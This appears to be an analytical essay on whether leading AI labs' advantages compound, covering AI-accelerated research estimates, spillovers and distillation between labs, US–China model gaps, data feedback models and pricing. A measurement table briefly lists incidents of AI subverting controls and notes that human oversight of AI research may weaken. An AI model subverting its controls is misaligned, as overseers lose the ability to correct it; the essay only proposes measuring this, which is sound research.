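AI improves through better software and through more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, software progress must triple to three units. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the total, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

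Software progress depends on researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, the pace of progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore corresponds to 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra thinks the labour figure may now be about 10, because faster progress has also used up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12.

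With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the labour needed would be the cube of the software speed-up instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times as much. So if computing power is severely short, AI would already have to be helping researchers enormously.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's numbers into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That is about the speed-up you get if AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

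The estimates look inconsistent until one separates what they measure:

| What sped up | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.04–1.2 | METR's study of developers |
| Work by Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | Staff survey |
| Work by Anthropic's staff with internal models, autumn 2026 | about 12 | Informal staff estimates |
| Labour needed to explain METR's finding | 4–9, now perhaps 10 | Cotra's calculation |
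| Anthropic's overall progress | 1.9 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |
| Overall progress, effect of AI alone | 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR |

A twelvefold gain in labour would speed up software research about 3.5 times with equal weights, or 2.3 times with Ho and Whitfill's weights. If software used to contribute half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 2.2 or 1.6. Both are within METR's range, so the staff's estimate is more plausible than it sounds.

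Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down. Their individual methods give a wider range of dates. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match a speed-up of 1.7, the median date is February 2027. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates gives mid-2028.

### What could flatten the curve

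Chan and colleagues think the evidence on computing power is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, more efficient software lets a lab run more of them on the same chips. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but others may appear only near full scale. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question by randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. To be sure of the answer, a lab would have to run this experiment near the frontier, which few organizations could afford.

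Ideas also get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that labs have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. The estimates of r include this effect, which matters more when progress is fast. With an r of 1.2, tripling software efficiency every year requires research effort to grow about 2.5-fold a year. Tripling it every four months requires effort to grow almost 16-fold a year. Hiring can't increase effort that fast, so AI's contribution has to keep growing quickly to sustain the faster pace.

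Testing ideas may be the slowest part of AI research. If AI helps researchers come up with ideas and code them more quickly, a lab can end up with more ideas than it has time to test. This should be less of a problem for AI researchers than for biologists, because AI researchers can run their tests on computers, but they still have to wait for chips and for training runs that take months. Labs can avoid some of that wait by improving a model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far this can go.

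People may also remain a bottleneck for tasks that AI can't do. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI raises research capacity in the long run only as fast as the slower of two processes: how quickly AI's effective computing power grows, and how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. A lab with millions of AI coders could still have to wait for a few people to decide what to try next.

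So far, none of this has visibly slowed Anthropic. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The finding is better evidence about the next year than about r, because a lab can speed up for a while as it automates more of its work even if r is below 1.

### Own experience or better tools?

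In the pricing models, a firm lowers its costs through its own production, and its rival can't buy that advantage. AI labs, however, sell some of what their research produces. When Anthropic develops a better coding model, other companies can soon pay to use it and speed up their own work without having done the research, much as a chip factory benefits from machines that an equipment maker improved with another customer. For the buyer, this part of the speed-up isn't learning by doing, and it gives the seller a lead only until the product is on sale.

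The delay before release can still be valuable. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the rise was steady, the models from three months before November made progress about 1.45 times as fast, and those from nine months before gave almost no speed-up. A rival whose own models are nine months behind, but which can buy Anthropic's after three months, would then get almost two-thirds of Anthropic's speed-up instead of hardly any, provided that it can use the models equally well.

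Learning by doing is relevant to that proviso. Chan and colleagues think AI companies have unmatched data and expertise on their own workflows. A lab that has spent a year handing over research to AI may know which tasks to delegate, how to check the results and which experiments are worth running. Anthropic evidently believes it has know-how that its products don't reveal, since it redacted METR's report to keep such information from other developers.

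METR's figure of 1.9 includes all of this, plus whatever Anthropic gained from outside research and hiring. It shows that the company's progress has sped up, but not how much of the increase a rival could buy. Attributing the whole speed-up to a private learning curve would overstate Anthropic's advantage.

### What the labs could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measurements that would replace some of this guesswork. They also cover human oversight of AI research, which could weaken as people do less of the work. The main ones are:

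| Measurement | What it would help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which parts of research AI could take over next |
| Randomized trials comparing people and AI | How large the gains are, without relying on people's impressions |
| Staff surveys | Where staff notice gains, and whether safety research keeps pace |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks still hold people up |
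| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff or adding to their work |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to experiments and other uses |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff | How far research depends on computers instead of people |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps to set the direction of research |
| Lists of what AI systems may do | How much AI can do without asking a person |
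| Reviews of past oversight | How often errors got past human checks |
| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Whether people still control the process |

Companies could fairly easily collect the figures on headcount, computing power and spending. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that labs report them to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Data on how labs divide their spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research would also improve the estimates of r.

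A randomized trial could separate the effects of a lab's experience from those of its tools. The lab would give some of its researchers its newest internal model and others only the model it sells. The difference in productivity between the two groups would measure the value of early access. Comparing the second group with researchers at another lab who use the same model, with similar tasks and computing power, would show how much productivity depends on knowing how to use it.

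## How fast does a leading lab's knowledge reach its rivals?

The two labs in the earlier example shared nothing, so the laggard stayed three months behind. Real labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, copy methods that work and train their models on each other's outputs. These spillovers narrow the gap only if the laggard gains more from them than the leader does.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to labs that are short of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. If a new method doubles what every lab can do with its chips, Anthropic's relative advantage stays the same.

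### Published work and staff moves

Published research gives rivals new algorithms and training methods that they can use once they have tested them. Leading labs can also use what their rivals publish. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, has published a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power and a design that reduces the memory a model needs, and richer labs are free to adopt both. Some published ideas help the leaders more. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, saves proportionally more computing power in larger training runs.

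A researcher who changes jobs can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. This can happen as fast as a lab can hire, but Epoch AI doubts that the movement of researchers favours laggards. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller labs such as France's Mistral, but others move the other way. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

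### Rebuilding a method that works

A lab can also work out for itself how a rival did something. Just knowing that a method works is valuable, because it helps other labs decide where to put their effort.

Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, and may have taken half as much computing power to train.

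Reasoning models spread faster, with several labs releasing their own within months of OpenAI announcing the first one, o1. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training computation, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. The true lag was probably longer, since OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it.

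If that rumour is right, the fastest copier was another leading lab. Rebuilding a method takes chips and skilled staff, so this channel may help the leaders keep up with each other more than it helps labs that are far behind. Even if a lagging lab understood a new method immediately, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research.

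### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. The student gains some of the teacher's skills, though its developer may learn little about how to build a model as strong as the teacher. Laggards benefit most, because a leader has no stronger outside model to train on.

Distillation can also be very fast. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of these, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) 3.4 million, and DeepSeek 150,000. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

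Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) this way. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass on skills from R1 to smaller models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (advanced science) |
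|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student comes fairly close to its teacher, but the smallest ones fall well short, especially on the harder tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller could keep its teacher's broad range of skills.

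How much computing power distillation saves also depends on the test. It cut the pre-training computation needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI puts more weight on evidence from many tests at once, though it admits this evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

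From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a lagging lab needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. For example, a fourfold cut would put a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power in the position of a lab with 40% of it.

Student models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Training a model to reason well in many settings also usually takes a lot of reinforcement learning, and for that a lab needs its own chips and training environments.

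People disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a US official saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Anthropic also attributes much of the progress to distillation, but it competes with these labs and supports the export controls that their success seems to undermine.

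### What closes the channels

A leader can limit distillation by keeping its strongest models in-house or selling them only to chosen customers. METR's work at Anthropic covered internal models that were ahead of the public ones. Rivals can't train on the outputs of such models until the lab releases them, and outsiders who compare only public models will underestimate the lead.

Labs also try to detect customers who collect outputs for training. Anthropic says it looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks accounts more strictly and is developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. This didn't stop the practice at first. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026, well over the total for all three labs in the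 February announcement.

By November, the safeguards seemed to be working better. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blame them for delays to Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release that month.

Chip controls weaken every channel, because a lab needs chips to test published ideas, rebuild a rival's method or train a student model. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

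Releasing models less often would by itself increase Moonshot's average lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches the best American model from four months earlier. With a release every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before each new release, and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, the lag averages ten months.

The model mentioned earlier, in which a follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month, shows how these restrictions affect a lead in the long run. Measured in doublings of software efficiency, the gap settles at

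leader's extra progress per month / share of the gap closed per month

If the leader's own research gives it an extra 0.1 doublings of efficiency a month and spillovers close 10% of the gap each month, the gap settles at one doubling, so the leader is twice as efficient as its rivals. If tighter controls reduce the monthly spillover to 5% of the gap, the gap settles at two doublings, or a factor of four. If AI research tools then double the leader's extra progress, the factor rises to 16. The gap keeps growing only if spillovers stop completely or the leader's extra progress keeps increasing.

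### How large are the gaps?

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that published time lags usually show how long ago the leader reached the laggard's present level. The laggard may take more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. For example, a lab that is four months behind by this measure but progresses at half the leader's speed will need eight months. Measured lags also fluctuate because labs release models only every few weeks or months.

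The leading labs are close in capability. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that score above 155 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google passed that score two weeks later, and Meta did so in April. In the most recent ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese entrepreneur's commentary on why American models are ahead again.

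More developers now compete on both price and quality. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, tracks which models offer the best performance available at their price. The number of developers with at least one such model rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays in this group for only a few months. The number of language model developers in the brief's data rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

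This is good evidence that no firm controls the market, but weaker evidence about leads in research, because a developer can join the group with a cheap model that is far from the best. The OECD also warns that self-improving models, accumulated learning and selective access to the best systems could make leadership last longer.

The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones has been a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists these estimates:

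| Published | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability since January | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The last two rows of the table cover particular skills, so we can't read the whole table as one trend. The overall lag grew only slightly between the first two estimates. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had already put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

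Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

For Chinese labs, Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 14. On its index, every model at the frontier in that period was American. But other measures gave very different impressions during 2026:

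- In March, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford's AI Index. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes the index's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed".
- In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to current American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI thinks the gap is widening.
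- In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports.
- In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought the gap could shrink to weeks.
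- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that it could grow to as much as nine months.

In Artificial Analysis's latest ranking, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes 12th with a score of 47, 18 points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning problems, real software engineering tasks and more private tests. 祁 notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version. So the drop to 12th doesn't show that Moonshot lost ground, though the new tests may have exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed.

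A model can also match a rival's model within months and still score well below the best ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored about 51 on the old Artificial Analysis index, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days on one index but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another.

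### Are the leaders pulling away?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the three or four leading AI labs are starting to pull away from the rest. In an April 2026 interview on the 20VC podcast (*DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, 2026), the host asked him whether AI models were becoming interchangeable or whether one or two would keep accelerating ahead. Hassabis replied that for those leading labs, "the gap is starting to pull away", according to a transcript by Versolexis.

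Hassabis gave two reasons. The labs' coding and maths tools help them build the next generation of models, and existing ideas are yielding less, which favours labs that can invent new ones. Only the first is the feedback that makes AI research resemble a learning curve, because the second could widen the gap even if AI did none of the research. Hassabis sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has an interest in presenting Google DeepMind as hard to catch.

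Epoch AI published a more cautious view of the same mechanism on the day the interview came out. It judged that the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It also thought these gains could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

祁 adds that the feedback and the limits on distillation reinforce each other. When American labs sold access to better models, Chinese labs also got better models to learn from. If American labs block distillation while using their best models for their own research, their progress will help them more and their rivals less. 祁 considers this a possibility to watch over the next two or three years, but says there isn't yet enough evidence that such a gap has formed.

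A growing time lag between labs would be better evidence that Hassabis is right than a growing gap in benchmark points, because the points gap also grows when every lab speeds up and the time lag stays the same. However, a growing time lag takes a while to appear.

Suppose the leaders' pace doubled in October 2025, roughly as METR found for Anthropic, while the open-weight labs kept their old pace and started three months behind. Their measured lag would stay at three months until January 2026, when they would reach the level the leaders had in October 2025, before speeding up. The lag would then grow to four months in March and 7.5 months in October 2026.

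Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 fits this well. Its October estimate of six to seven months for cyber is also close, but it covers only one skill, and the UK institute had found a similar lag in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days don't fit at all. So the data could mean that the leaders have begun to pull away or that the lag has barely changed.

A clearer test would use the same private questions every few months and include the labs' unreleased models. A lag that kept growing would support the claim that the leaders are pulling away, but it wouldn't show that their tools were the cause. Since November, chip controls and blocked distillation could also explain why Chinese labs fall behind.

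Labs with plenty of chips but weaker models of their own, such as Meta, would make a better comparison. Meta reached a score of 155 on Epoch AI's index about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic. If such labs fell further behind, Hassabis's explanation would look stronger, especially if assessments like METR's found that AI sped up research less at these labs than at the leaders. If they kept pace using tools they had bought, the leaders would be getting little lasting advantage from their own tools.

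## Can sales and revenue widen a lab's lead, and can a laggard price its way back?

In the pricing models, a laggard can catch up by selling cheaply, because each sale gives it experience. When an AI lab makes a sale, the customer's use of the model may reveal mistakes and produce data for training the next one, and the lab can spend the revenue on computing power.

A lab learns by doing when it learns from customers' use of its models. Spending revenue to improve those models is ordinary reinvestment, and the money needn't come from customers. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

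### How much does a lab learn from its customers?

Companies can learn from the use of some products much more easily than others. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives Google's search engine as a strong case, because searches reveal what people want and the learning is fully automatic. The use of cars and furniture is hard to track, and their makers learn little from it. Chatbot developers have had to build ways to get feedback, such as asking users to choose between two answers or to rate one.

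A lab may learn less from business customers than their spending suggests. Hagiu points out that a company can buy a customized model that improves as its employees use it, without the developer's general model learning anything from that use. The improvement makes the customer more reluctant to switch, but it doesn't help the lab build its next model.

There is little evidence on how large these effects are. ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, notes that few empirical studies exist. One study found that search engines' results improve with more data on past searches, but a search engine's gains from clicks are weak evidence of how much an AI lab would gain from chats.

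Earlier sections described much stronger evidence that computing power speeds up research. It is less clear how much of that computing power depends on sales, since investors and parent companies also pay for it.

### When customer data keeps a leader in front

Hagiu and Wright (2020; journal version 2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms whose products improve with customer data. The firms have the same production cost, and customers agree on which product is better, so in each period one firm wins all the customers and the other gets no data. In Cabral and Riordan's model, by contrast, tastes vary and the laggard keeps making some sales.

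A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. Here s is its value without any customer data, and f(N) is the value the firm has added after winning N periods. To predict the winner, one calculates the average value of each firm's learning if it won every period from now on, giving less weight to later periods:

A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N + 1) + δ² f(N + 2) + …]

As before, δ is the discount factor. The laggard wins if

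laggard's s − leader's s ≥ leader's A − laggard's A

Whichever firm wins the first period also wins all later ones, because each win improves its product further.

As an illustration, suppose that each period of data adds 1 to a product's value, up to a maximum of 10. The leader has reached the maximum and the laggard has no data. The table shows how much better the laggard's product must be, apart from the data, for it to win:

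| | Advantage the laggard needs |
|---|---|
| Both products are free and prices can't fall | 10 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Discount factor of 0.952 | 2.3 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.5 |

If the laggard's product is otherwise 3 better and the discount factor is 0.952, the laggard wins even though its product is currently worth 7 less to customers. It has to charge 7 below cost in the first period, 6 below in the second and so on. It loses 28 per customer before it breaks even in the eighth period, and eventually it can charge 3 above cost.

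When the two products are equally good apart from the data and both firms learn equally well, the firm with more data keeps its lead at any discount factor. To catch up, the laggard needs a better product or a better way of learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, a product that keeps improving for 11 periods instead of 10 would be enough.

The first row of the table matters for chatbots because many people use them for free. A laggard can't easily charge less than zero, so it can't cut its price to compensate users for a worse product while it collects data. It could instead offer more generous free use or pay other companies to promote its chatbot.

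Customers' expectations can also protect the leader. If a product improves while customers are using it, they care how many others will choose it. In the example with a discount factor of 0.952, the laggard needs an advantage of 1.9 if customers coordinate on the product that is best for them, but 2.3 if they always expect each other to stay with the leader.

Hagiu and Wright also consider making the leader share its data. This would help the laggard catch up, but a laggard that expects the data has less reason to sell cheaply now. Customers can therefore be worse off, mainly when the laggard's product is good enough that the laggard would otherwise have offered large discounts.

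Hagiu thinks AI laggards can usually get around a leader's data advantage by buying data, using public datasets or starting from an open model. Truly unique customer data is rare. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) similarly concludes that data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects do, where a product is valuable because other people use it.

### A model of whole economies

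The RAND model mentioned earlier, from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), includes both learning from use and reinvestment. Sytsma uses it to study when a temporary lead in advanced AI becomes self-reinforcing. In the model, the leader and follower are economies, such as countries or blocs of allies, and AI can do any work that people can.

The model tracks four gaps between them: in the quality of AI technology (T), in how widely the economy deploys it (D), in the hardware available to run it (H) and in other capital (K). Together these determine the gap in income per person (Y). All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means that the two are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has faded, the first three gaps change as follows:

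dT/dt = a × T + b × min(D, H)

dD/dt = c × T + f × D − k × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = m × Y + n × H

The coefficients a, f and n show whether each gap tends to grow or shrink by itself. For example, a is negative if the follower copies technology faster than the leader's technology improves itself. The leader learns from deployment at rate b, and better technology leads to wider deployment at rate c. The coefficient k measures how much the leader slows down when it wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, and m measures how much of the leader's extra income goes into hardware.

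When hardware is plentiful, the income gap is

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

When hardware is scarce, H replaces D, because the economy can't use AI that it has no chips to run. Sytsma considers two extremes for capital. It either adjusts immediately, so that K matches the gap in productivity, or closes only 7% to 12% of its distance from the income gap each year. This gives four cases:

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
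|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Gaps shrink if a + f < 0 and a × f > b × c | Gaps shrink if a + n + m < 0 and a × (n + m) > b × m |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same conditions, but income responds more slowly | Technology, hardware and capital must be stable together, with no simple formula |

The scarce-hardware cases also require k to be greater than f, which always holds if the deployment gap tends to shrink by itself.

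In the condition a × f > b × c, the left side represents the follower's copying and the natural limits to deployment, which close the gaps. The right side represents the loop in which better AI leads to wider use, and wider use leads to better AI. If the loop is strong enough, the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks to the follower and the AI can't improve itself.

In one of Sytsma's examples, a, f and n are all −0.15, b is 0.2, c is 0.4 and m is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the left side is 0.0225 and the right side is 0.08, so the gaps grow. Once hardware becomes scarce, the comparison is between 0.015 and 0.010, so the gaps shrink. A chip shortage can therefore stop a loop that would otherwise favour the leader. But if the leader reinvests enough of its income, the shortage protects the leader instead, because the follower can't afford to keep up.

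### How often the leader pulls away

Sytsma runs the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades, and each run covers 20 years. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Capital | Gap shrinks | Gap grows, but income ratio stays below 100 | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
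|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the gap grows, but a longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely. About half of all runs reach a hundredfold difference in income. In 96% of these, the technology gap reinforces itself (*a* is positive). Another 80 runs reach that difference mainly through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the loop between technology and deployment.

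These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. Sytsma draws a uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so by assumption a is positive in 62.5% of runs, which makes the technology gap self-reinforcing. The gap grows in all of those runs. For two labs that have fully automated their research and share nothing, a would be positive exactly when r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

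Sytsma's range may also understate how quickly AI labs copy each other. Sytsma bases the lower limit, −0.30, on how quickly ordinary research becomes obsolete. At that value, the technology gap closes by about 26% a year if nothing else affects it. In the previous section's example, a follower closes 10% of the gap each month, which corresponds to an a of about −1.26. With plentiful hardware and the other coefficients in the middle of their ranges, the gaps would shrink at −1.26 but grow at any value that Sytsma tested.

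### When the follower can still intervene

Sytsma also tests what a follower can do once the leader's income is five times its own, using the runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap. In the first policy, denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and learning. In the second, containment, it limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevents a hundredfold gap by year 20:

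| Policy | Technology gap reinforces itself | Technology gap doesn't reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helps, but strong denial still prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing case when the follower starts early enough.

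The model can't directly test whether a laggard firm can catch up by cutting prices. Nobody in it sets prices strategically, neither policy is a price cut, and an AI lab can't restrict its rival's chip supply as a government can. We can still get a rough idea by treating a temporary price cut as a jump in the laggard's deployment.

In Sytsma's example of a strong loop, a and f are −0.2 and b and c are 0.9. If hardware is plentiful, the sum T + D then doubles about once a year, whichever side it favours. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.65 times as good as the laggard's (T = 0.5) and it deploys 1.65 times as much AI (D = 0.5). To turn the loop in its favour, the laggard has to cut its price enough to deploy more than 1.65 times as much AI as the leader, which makes the sum negative. If it deploys only 1.35 times as much (D = −0.3), the sum falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the leader needs about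 2.3 years to rebuild its advantage.

So in both this model and Hagiu and Wright's, a small discount achieves little, because the laggard has to win enough use to reverse the direction of the feedback.

### How buyers respond to cheaper models

Demirer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how AI buyers behave. They use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, and from business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, so market shares there don't represent the whole industry.

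In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. The open-weight share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share below 30% throughout.) The discount didn't win open-weight models most of the market, possibly because benchmarks miss differences in quality or because buyers worry about privacy and support.

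Buyers switch quickly when a model suits them. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of use, and none of them existed that February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each held the largest share at some point that year. By mid-2025, about half of firms on Azure used more than one model in a given month, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model.

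The clearest example of buying market share is xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model released in late August 2025. xAI subsidized it and made it free in some coding apps, and it won a very large share within a week. It replaced Anthropic's models as the most popular choice for programming. But use of the other leading models continued on trend, so Grok Code Fast 1 seems to have enlarged the market. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, had a similar effect in February 2025.

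This differs from Cabral and Riordan's model, where one firm's sale is always the other's loss. xAI could gain experience this way, but it didn't deprive Anthropic of any. We can't tell how much xAI learned from the extra use, because Demirer and colleagues observe prices and use but not what developers learn.

Most use goes to AI models well below the frontier, and different models lead in different kinds of work, whereas in Hagiu and Wright's model firms compete in a single race for all customers. Use can still be very concentrated within one kind of work. In translation, the Herfindahl index was close to 0.8, the value it would have if there were only two firms and one had almost 90% of use. A data advantage might therefore last longer in a specialized use than in the market as a whole.

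### When the leaders cut prices too

In the summer of 2026, the leading labs cut prices too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on July 30. OpenAI's own chart suggests that without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the price than China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, prices it first presented as temporary.

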